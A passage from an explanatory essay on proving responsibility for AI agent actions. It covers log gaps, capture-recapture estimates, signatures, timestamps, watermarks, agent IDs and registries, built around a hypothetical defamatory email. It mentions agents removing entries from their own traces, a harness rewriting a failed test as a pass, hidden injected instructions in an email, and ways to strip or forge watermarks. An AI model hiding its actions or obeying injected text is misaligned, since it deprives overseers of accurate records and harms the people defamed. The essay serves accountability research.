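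In another test, with five record formats, the comparison caught 109 of 115 alterations, including 43 of 44 omissions. False alarms are harder to judge in this test because they depend on a list of exemptions for text that harnesses legitimately add. With the exemptions the researchers had chosen in advance, the comparison flagged 37 of 115 unaltered records. After they had seen the records and extended the list, it flagged one.

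Like a mail gateway, the ledger is only as trustworthy as whoever keeps it, and in these tests Dai and colleagues kept it themselves. They therefore retrieved the model provider's copies of all 708 calls from the stricter test. Every copy matched the ledger exactly, and the comparison gave the same results when it used the copies. If the firm's agent used an outside provider that kept such copies, the accountant could ask a court for them, and they might include the model's instruction to send the tenth email.

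But the provider would see only what the model wrote. The firm's software could change the text before sending it, or never send it. Dai and colleagues built a similar case, in which a harness changed a failed software test to a pass before the result reached either the model or the record, so the model traffic also showed a pass. Only the ledger's record of how the test program had ended revealed the change, and it did so in all 11 runs where there was a failure to hide. For the tenth email, the mail service's records would have to provide that evidence.

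### Estimating what no log caught

When every available log is incomplete, capture-recapture, a method ecologists use to measure animal populations they can't count in full, can estimate how many actions none of the logs recorded. It does this by checking one log against another to estimate how much each misses.

Suppose an agent's own log lists 80 actions and a gateway's log lists 60, of which 48 appear in both. The gateway recorded 48 of the 80 actions in the agent's log, or 60%. If it also recorded 60% of all the agent's actions, its 60 entries are 60% of the total, which must be 100:

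N = (80 × 60) / 48 = 100

Together the logs list 80 + 60 − 48 = 92 different actions. The estimate therefore implies that eight actions are in neither log.

Statisticians use the same calculation to estimate the size of human populations from two overlapping lists. *Generating contingency tables with fixed marginal probabilities and dependence structures* (2023) describes its assumptions. The population must not change, and every record must match correctly between the lists. At least one list must give everyone the same chance of appearing. Appearing in one list must not affect the chance of appearing in the other, and nobody can verify this from the two lists alone.

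In *Estimating the agent actions that no log recorded*, Theodoro (2026) tested the method on AI agents. The main study replayed recorded agent sessions while the relays that carried log entries broke down and restarted. It used three records of each run: the agent software's activity reports, the access logs of the services it called, and the final state of the environment, including any messages sent. A separate counter, not used in the estimate, gave the true number of actions, between 316 and 353 per run. On average, 6.8% of a run's actions were missing from all three records.

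The 95% confidence interval contained the true number in 269 of the 277 runs that Theodoro kept, and the estimate was typically off by about four actions. Theodoro planned 300 runs but excluded 23 for technical faults, mostly when the laptop running the study went to sleep or was on battery. Counting all 23 as failures gives 269 of 300, or 89.7%, which doesn't establish that the method met its 90% target.

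Success depended on including the final state, which failed in a different way from the other two records. The activity reports and access logs lost entries in the same outages, so their overlap gave little information about what both had missed. With only those two records, the interval contained the true number in 10 of the 277 runs. The final state didn't depend on the relays, though it missed actions that the agent had later undone or overwritten.

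### Why deliberate omission defeats the estimate

In earlier studies, Theodoro simulated losses from complete records. In one test, the logs lost more entries for actions that the final-state record couldn't show. The share of intervals containing the true number fell to 0.647 when the loss rate for those actions was a tenth higher than for others, and to 0.187 when it was a fifth higher. The intervals were hardly any wider than before, so readers couldn't tell from the result that it was wrong.

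Deliberate omission is loss of this kind, because the operator chooses which entries to leave out based on what they reveal. Suppose the agent in the earlier example, with logs of 80 and 60 entries, actually took 110 actions. The extra ten were defamatory emails, and the operator kept them out of both logs. The logs still share 48 entries, so the estimate is still 100. As in Zhao's proof, an honest history and a dishonest one have produced the same records.

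The result is different if the operator controls only the agent's log. If the gateway records 60% of the defamatory emails, as it does of everything else, its log now has six more entries:

N = (80 × 66) / 48 = 110

The estimate is correct even though the operator removed all ten emails from its own log, because the gateway was equally likely to record any action. Even without statistics, an auditor could read six of the defamatory emails in the gateway's log. To avoid detection, the operator would have to send the worst emails by a route the gateway doesn't cover.

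Theodoro tested something similar by giving an agent a tool that ran many actions from one script, which the logs listed as a single call. The agent ran 86% of its actions through the tool, and the share of intervals containing the true number fell to 0.759. In another simulation, Theodoro forged 5% of the lines in all three records, and no interval contained the true number. Nobody tried to cheat in the main study, so its good result applies to accidental loss. Theodoro also notes that researchers have observed agents removing entries from their own traces, so entries may disappear without the operator choosing to remove them.

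Even a correct estimate that a firm's logs missed about eight actions wouldn't tell the accountant whether one of them was the email about her. The method is more useful to an auditor who has thousands of actions to check and wants to know whether a log is complete enough to rely on.

### How accidental loss provides an excuse

If an outside record shows that an entry is missing, the firm can say that its software lost it, which could be true. Jing (2026), in *Separation of Duties for Privileged LLM Agents*, found that when several programs wrote to the same agent log at once, 9.66% of the records disappeared with two programs, 21.93% with four and 31.32% with eight. Some lines were also damaged, and software reading the log skipped them without a warning. The log was complete when actions ran one at a time, so a firm could test its log that way, find nothing wrong and still lose entries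 when several programs write at once.

Losses like this also happened before AI agents. *Ellipsis* (2022) describes a test in which Linux Audit, a standard tool for recording activity on a computer, monitored drone-control software. The tool lost events whenever the software ran more than 100 times a second, because the space for events waiting to be recorded filled up.

To see how much this helps a dishonest firm, let d be the share of firms that would deliberately remove an entry like the tenth email, and let a be the chance of losing it by accident. The chance that someone removed a missing entry on purpose is:

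d / (d + (1 − d)a)

The table assumes that 5% of firms would remove the entry. That figure is invented, as is the 0.1% in the last row.

| Cause of accidental loss | Chance of losing the entry by accident | Chance that a missing entry was deliberate |
|---|---|---|
| Eight programs writing at once | 31.32% | 14% |
| Four programs writing at once | 21.93% | 19% |
| Two programs writing at once | 9.66% | 35% |
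| Rare faults in a reliable log | 0.1% | 98% |

A missing entry is weak evidence against a firm when its log is unreliable, because honest firms also lose entries through carelessness and a dishonest firm can pass off a deliberate omission as the same mistake. If the log is reliable, the gap is hard to explain innocently.

In Jing's tests, no records were lost when programs took turns by locking the file and saved each entry to disk before continuing. This simple fix made each write take about 4.5 times as long, but a firm whose agent sends ten emails a day would hardly notice. A court could reasonably ask why the firm hadn't used it.

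The kind of record the firm kept matters, because some records leave out most of what happened by design. *Plans They Abandon, Reports They Author* (2026) compared agents' own reports with logs from 5,115 sessions and found that the reports left out 90.6% of actions on average. The typical session had 59 actions and the typical report made four claims, so most of this was ordinary summarising. If the firm's only record was the agent's summary, we could infer very little from the tenth email's absence.

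The accountant can also test the excuse. She could ask whether two programs were writing to the log when the agent sent the email, which should be rare in a small firm. She could also count the missing entries. If the mail service lists 300 emails from the agent that month, a loss rate of 9.66% would mean about 29 missing entries, so the explanation fails if the log lacks only the one about her. The firm could still claim that a single entry was lost by accident, but if each entry was equally likely to be lost, the chance of losing that one was one in 300. A firm that expected this test could also delete a few dozen harmless entries, so the excuse will keep some value until operators are held responsible for unreliable logs as well as for missing entries.

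## What do a signature, a watermark or an agent ID prove about who is responsible?

Suppose the law required the firm's software to sign all ten emails as it sent them. The tenth, which falsely accuses the accountant of stealing, would then carry a valid signature. She would no longer have to find a missing entry in the record or persuade anyone that a missing signature looks bad. But she would still have to connect the signature to a person or company that can answer for the harm, and the firm could dispute that connection.

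### Using a key and meaning the words

A valid signature on the tenth email shows that a person or program used the firm's private key. A signature on a paper contract is also evidence of agreement, because people usually know roughly what they are signing, but a signature that software adds to every outgoing email is not.

*Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (Surapani, Kakitapelli and colleagues, 2026) points out that four different parties may request a task, choose the action, hold the credentials and receive the request. In the firm, the signature identifies only the key, which the software around the model held. An employee may have asked the agent to answer a client's question, the model wrote the answer, and the mail service received it.

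The words may have come from outside the firm. Suppose the client's last email contained hidden text telling any AI that read it to add the claim about the accountant. The model follows the instruction, and the software signs the result. *Attesting Outputs and Delegation Ancestry in Multi-Agent AI Systems* (Liu and Yu, 2026) describes a scheme in which the operator's software signs a digest of every output. The signature records what the software released, regardless of who put the idea into the model's input, and Liu and Yu accept this limitation.

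The firm could require an employee to approve each email with their own key. That would come closer to showing intent, because it would tie one named person to one text. But *Authenticated Delegation and Authorized AI Agents* (South, Marro et al., 2025) describes the risk of "prompt fatigue", where people who get too many permission requests grant them without checking them properly. An employee who might read ten emails a day before approving them probably wouldn't read a thousand.

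Many keys don't identify a particular agent either. *AI Identity* (Otsuka, Toyoda and Leung, 2026) cites figures showing that 45.6% of organisations run agents on shared keys for online services, and that only 21.9% treat each agent as having an identity of its own. If three employees and five programs share a key, a signature made with it identifies only the firm. That may be enough for the accountant, who wants the firm to pay, but the firm will find it harder to work out what to switch off.

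### "My key was stolen"

The firm can also say that a thief signed the tenth email, and sometimes this is true. Chan, Kolt and colleagues (2024), in *IDs for AI Systems*, warn that an attacker's agent could pose as somebody else's, and that the innocent person might lack the money or expertise to show what had gone wrong. They think an ID should probably not be the only evidence in an investigation.

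The date on a signature is unreliable because the signer's software writes it, and anyone with the key can enter a false one. Suppose the agent sends the tenth email on Monday and the accountant complains on Wednesday. On Thursday the firm announces that someone stole its key and revokes it, meaning that others should no longer accept it. If revocation cancels every signature made with that key, the firm can disown the email after seeing the complaint.

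An independent timestamp removes that option. An outside service receives a digest of the signed email, adds the time and signs both, which proves that the signature existed by that time.

| When the outside service timestamped the signature | What the firm can say about a thief |
|---|---|
| Before the date the firm gives for the theft | Nothing, because the thief didn't have the key yet |
| After that date, but before the firm revoked the key | A thief may have signed it, if the theft really happened by then |
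| After the firm revoked the key | A thief may have signed it, and recipients should have rejected it |
| Never | A thief may have signed it at any time and backdated it |

Most disputes would fall in the second row, because the firm reports its own break-in and can choose a convenient date for it. The law could hold the firm responsible for every signature timestamped before revocation unless the firm proves an earlier theft. The firm would then want to report thefts quickly and would have less to gain from leaking its own key on purpose. Figuera's Sello also uses revocation as the cutoff when a service's key is stolen.

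Short-lived keys further limit a firm's ability to blame a signature on a stolen key. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* recommends credentials that expire and that the agent can't transfer. If the firm replaces its key every hour, a key stolen on Friday doesn't explain a signature timestamped on Monday afternoon. The firm would have to claim that the key was stolen during the hour it was valid.

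The other nine emails also count against the firm. If it stands by those nine, which were signed with the same key on the same day, then to blame a thief for the disputed email it has to claim that someone took the key, got into the mail account, and used both only to send one email slandering an accountant.

Liu and Yu's records include creation and expiry times, but the operator's own software fills them in, and the scheme is designed to work without a public log. Their prototype also has no way to tell everyone who checks signatures that a key has been revoked. A court would want an outside timestamp as well.

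### When one agent gives work to another

Suppose the firm's agent asked a background-checking company's agent for notes on the accountant, and the false claim in the email came from those notes. The accountant needs to know which company released the words and whether the firm asked for them. The firm needs to know this too if it wants the other company to share the cost.

Liu and Yu collect separate evidence for the words and for the request. For the words, the software that runs each agent signs a digest of what the agent releases, using a key the agent never holds. For the request, each company's record refers back to the record of whoever gave it the task. The records also include the length of the chain, so a checker can tell if someone has removed a record.

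The simplest way to make the back-reference is for the background-checking company to put a digest of the firm's record into its own record and sign the result. A variant uses a tree of digests. Where companies don't fully trust each other, Liu and Yu prefer that both sign the same statement, covering the firm's record and everything in the new one.

Someone who steals the background-checking company's key could try to make it look as if the firm had ordered a smear. The thief can compute the digest of any firm record they can see and sign a new record that points to it. A checker using the simple version or the tree would accept the forgery, but one using the co-signed version would reject it because that version requires the firm's signature.

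Co-signing requires the firm's signing service to be online whenever its agent passes work to another company. If the service doesn't respond, the handover fails. The added delay is small. In a test with a real language model and three services on one computer, the average task took 813 milliseconds with co-signing and 771 with no evidence. All 30 co-signed tasks passed the checks.

Co-signing protects the firm from false accusations better than it protects the accountant from the firm. If the firm runs every agent in the chain, it holds all the keys, so it can rewrite the latest part of the history and a checker will accept the new version under any of the three designs. Two colluding companies can fabricate a request from one to the other. The firm's signature also covers only a digest of the notes, so it doesn't show that anybody there read them.

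Signatures can show who sent what along a chain of agents, but not that each agent ran the model its operator declared. Zhou (2026), in *Governing Dynamic Capabilities*, proposes to check this by giving the declared model the same recorded input and comparing its output with the original. Suppose the firm's planning agent sends a request to the background-checking agent, which sends notes to the firm's drafting agent. If nobody can verify the background-checking agent, a perfect rerun of the drafting agent proves only that it turned the notes into an email faithfully. The notes could have come from a different model than the one declared. Zhou proves that the same limit applies to every later agent, however reliably each can be rerun.

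Such agents may be common. Zhou tested nine models from seven providers, scoring reruns from 0 to 1 by how many characters matched. Scores ranged from 0.169 to 0.987. Zhou suggests putting a human reviewer, protected hardware or a second run after any agent that nobody can verify, so that later checks have a reliable starting point.

Even successful reruns leave room for the tenth email. If a model passes n independent checks, Zhou's bound on the share of other inputs where it could still behave differently from the declared model, at 99% confidence, is:

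1 − 0.01^(1/n)

For 50 checks, that is about 9%. An auditor could therefore pass the drafting agent and still know little about what it did at 14:02 on Monday.

None of this stops the accountant from suing the firm that sent the email. It mostly affects how the companies divide the blame, and few of them could produce even the signatures. Otsuka and colleagues found in April 2026 that OAuth, the standard for limited account access, handles a single handover of authority well, but that no standard in production use could be used to trace authority through several agents back to a person.

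### Counting favoured words

A watermark doesn't depend on the operator's key, so the firm can't blame a thief for it. The best-known method for text, which Kirchenbauer and colleagues proposed in 2023, works by nudging the model's choice of words. Before each word, a secret key and the preceding text divide the vocabulary into favoured and unfavoured words, and the model leans towards the favoured ones. A reader notices nothing. A detector with the key rebuilds each division and counts how many favoured words the text contains. (Real systems count tokens, which are words or parts of words.)

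Let T be the number of words, g the number of favoured ones, and γ the share of the vocabulary that is favoured each time. Unmarked text should contain about γT favoured words, and the test measures how far the count lies above that:

z = (g − γT) / √(Tγ(1 − γ))

Suppose the tenth email has 200 words, 130 of them favoured, and γ is 0.5. Unmarked text would have about 100 favoured words, with a standard deviation of √50, or 7.07. So z is 30/7.07, or 4.24. Fewer than one in 50,000 unmarked emails would have a count that high by chance.

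The result weakens quickly if the email is short or someone rewords it. The second row below is for an email with half its text reworded, assuming that half falls back to the 50% expected by chance.

| Email | Words | Favoured words | z |
|---|---|---|---|
| As the model wrote it | 200 | 130 | 4.24 |
| With half the words replaced | 200 | 115 | 2.12 |
| A shorter email with the same rate of favoured words | 40 | 26 | 1.90 |

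A provider could lower its threshold to 2 to catch the reworded email, though it would still miss the short one. Among a million unmarked 200-word emails, that threshold would wrongly flag roughly 20,000, compared with about 30 at a threshold of 4.

A missing watermark proves little. The firm could have used a model that has none, had a second model paraphrase the text, or sent an email too short to test. In 2025 and 2026, text watermarks generally survived light editing of a long passage, but not thorough paraphrasing or translation. South and colleagues cite unreliability as one reason watermarks and similar measures can't be the basis of accountability for agents.

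A dishonest firm could run its agent's email through a paraphraser to remove the watermark, then claim that the email must be somebody else's because the firm's provider marks everything its agent writes.

The firm may also have an excuse when a watermark is found. Someone who collects enough of a model's output can sometimes learn which words its watermark makes more common and imitate the pattern without the key. If that is possible, the firm can claim that an enemy wrote the tenth email and added the mark. Even an unforgeable watermark would normally identify only the model or its provider, which may have millions of customers. A provider could encode a customer number in the pattern, but a longer number requires more text.

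The accountant can't run the test herself, because the provider holds the detection key. If everyone could use the detector, a dishonest operator could keep rewording an email until the watermark disappeared. But with a private detector, she has to ask the provider for a result and trust the answer. Under some proposals to make developers liable, the provider would be giving evidence in a case where it might have to pay.

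Many of an agent's most harmful actions can't carry a watermark, because a watermark needs several acceptable words to choose between. A payment of $400 to a particular account has to contain that amount and that account number, and a command to delete a file has to name the file. Changing these details to fit a watermark's pattern would change what the agent did. For payments and tool calls, evidence has to come from signatures and other people's records.

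### What Article 50 requires

Article 50(2) of the EU AI Act requires providers of systems that generate synthetic audio, images, video or text to mark the output in a machine-readable form as artificially generated or manipulated. According to Lewis Silkin's *Council of the EU gives AI Omnibus final green light* (2026), the duty has applied since 2 August 2026 to systems that went on the market on or after that date, and older systems had until 2 December to comply. It is therefore already in force for both, unlike the logging duties for high-risk systems.

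The European Commission has given the providers help with the details. Its *Commission publishes Code of Practice on marking and labelling AI-generated content* (2026) announced a voluntary code in June, and Cobalt's *Digital Omnibus on AI* notes that the Commission has also published guidelines.

Article 50(2) would help the accountant if the firm claimed that an employee had typed the email, because a surviving mark would be evidence that AI wrote it. But a mark can disclose that content is artificial, as the article requires, without identifying the customer who asked for it, so the firm could still say that an outsider had used the same model.

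### IDs for agents

An agent ID is meant to identify who is responsible for an agent's actions, or at least help find them. *Visibility into AI Agents* (2024) suggests that a unique identifier could link an action to the agent, its user, its developer and the company that deployed it. Chan and colleagues would give an ID to each instance of an AI system, which is roughly one chat session with one user. The ID would combine a unique identifier with information such as a description of the system, its past incidents, and the IDs of any agents it created or that created it.

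An ID for the model alone wouldn't show who is responsible for an agent. *Who is the 'I' in AI?* (2026) points out that two agents running the same release share a digest of the model's weights. Even if someone had identified the model behind MJ Rathbun, any user of that model could have been the operator.

Chan and colleagues give the example of a scammer whose agent creates several helper agents to make phone calls. The phone company records each helper's ID. When victims complain, the police follow the links between IDs back to the first agent, then ask the company running it who the user was. Chan and colleagues concede that the police could also trace internet addresses, so in this case the IDs might only save time.

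An ID is useful as evidence only if an attacker can't alter it in transit, forge one in a trusted issuer's name, or attach a genuine one to a different agent. Chan and colleagues think encrypted connections and signatures can prevent the first two attacks. Preventing the third requires tying the ID to each output, much as C2PA ties a record of origin to an image. They don't address whether the information in the ID is correct, which a signature can't guarantee.

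An operator can also avoid the links by copying the text of one session into a new one, which gets a new ID with no connection to the old one. People who run their own models may have no ID at all. *Infrastructure for AI Agents* (2025) adds that attackers can steal IDs, so an operator could claim theft, as with a stolen key. In November 2025, the *International AI Safety Report 2025* said it was too early to tell whether such schemes would work at scale.

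### Proving that someone gave the agent permission

South and colleagues link an agent to its owner through existing website login systems. The owner logs in with an identity provider such as Google, which issues a signed token describing the owner. A second token describes the agent. The owner then signs a third, the delegation token, which refers to the other two and sets out what the agent may do and when the permission expires. A service can check all three tokens before acting on a request.

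If the firm's agent had presented such a token to the mail service, the accountant could show that a particular person had authorised the agent to send email from the firm's account, but not that this person had authorised the accusation. South and colleagues want permissions written as exact rules about accounts, files and websites, because ordinary software can enforce those. They consider limits written in plain language too unreliable to use alone. It is easy to write an exact rule about which clients an agent may email, but very hard to write one against defaming people.

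A narrow permission could even give the firm a new excuse. If the token allowed the agent to discuss only delivery dates, the firm could say that the email exceeded the agent's authority. Otsuka and colleagues note that the AI Act doesn't say who is responsible when an agent exceeds its mandate. A victim would want the law to ignore the limit unless the firm had enforced it.

The token is also only as informative as the login behind it. South and colleagues allow it to link to an email account, a staff account or a stronger digital identity. A throwaway email account would give the accountant a valid chain of signatures ending at an invented name. Using a large identity provider reduces the owner's privacy, since the provider can see which services the agent visits and build a profile of the owner.

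### What a registry has to check

A registry can replace the invented name with a legal one. *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026) distinguishes an identifier, which shows an agent took part in an activity, from a registration, which ties the agent to an identified legal person and to the documents that define its authority. *How to Count AIs* (2026) proposes a public registry of companies through which agents would do business. The registry would list each company's owners and public keys, so anyone dealing with an agent could check its signature against the list in milliseconds.

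Such a registry could lead the accountant to a defendant only if it confirmed that the company exists and that the person registering the agent is authorized to act for it. Otherwise anyone could register an agent in a rival's name. Whoever registers the agent would also have to prove control of its private key, for instance by signing a random number the registry had just sent. The registry would have to keep old entries and record when the company replaced the key, sold the agent or closed down, because the accountant needs to know who held the key on Monday.

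An accurate registry entry can still lead to the wrong person. *Accountable yet Anonymous AI Agents* predicts a black market in verified identities, as has happened with other real-name schemes, where an organiser pays or coerces someone to register for them, or impersonates that person. In the Chinese system it describes, a person who passes the face check once can register any number of agents, so one recruit could register hundreds for an organiser. A company can do something similar by using a properly registered subsidiary that has no money, in which case the accountant would win her case but collect nothing.

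### A public name or a sealed one

In June 2026 China released seven national standards for connecting agents, including how they identify themselves (Li, 2026, *China unveils national AI agent standards to accelerate interoperable AI ecosystem*). *Accountable yet Anonymous AI Agents* describes a separate identity system that ties each agent to a real person without revealing that person's identity to the websites and businesses the agent deals with. The system's developers planned to launch it publicly in the third quarter of 2026.

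The system splits the information between two agencies, so neither alone can trace an agent to a person. The Ministry of Public Security checks the person's identity and keeps a list matching names to reference numbers. The State Information Center keeps a list matching those numbers to agents' keys. To trace an agent, a legal authority orders the State Information Center to hand over the reference number, then orders the ministry to provide the matching name.

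With a public ID, the accountant could look up the operator the same afternoon. A client could check the ID before trusting an email, and a website could ban an operator whose agents kept causing trouble. With a sealed ID, the accountant has to persuade an authority to open it, and a banned operator can return with a new agent unless the registry prevents this. But a sealed ID lets people use an agent to look for a new job or ask about an illness without revealing their names to every business it contacts.

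Her claim might not qualify for an order. *Accountable yet Anonymous AI Agents* says tracing should be available for harms that people can sue over, but it also warns that tracing could spread from serious crime to civil disputes. Defamation is often a civil dispute. A sealed ID would help her only if the law said in advance that a person with a credible claim could get it opened.

The seal also protects people less from the state than from businesses. The same authorities can compel both agencies, no technical barrier stops an improper request, and the system doesn't tell people when someone has traced them. A cryptographic version could require several independent parties to cooperate before anyone learned the name, though a government might appoint all of them. *Binding Agent ID* (2025) describes a way to prove that a verified person or company stands behind an agent without revealing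 who it is. That protects the owner well, but a victim needs someone to be able to find out the name.

Companies have a weaker claim to a sealed ID than private people do, since their registration details are mostly public already. A firm that emails clients under its own name loses little if its agent's ID is public too. Private people have more to lose, so a sealed ID that a court can open after harm seems a reasonable compromise for them in places where courts actually restrain the authorities.

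Either kind of ID covers only registered agents. Registration in the Chinese system is voluntary, and its developers write that "A person who never links an agent is not responsible for it". An operator could therefore send nine harmless emails from a registered agent and a harmful tenth from an unregistered one.
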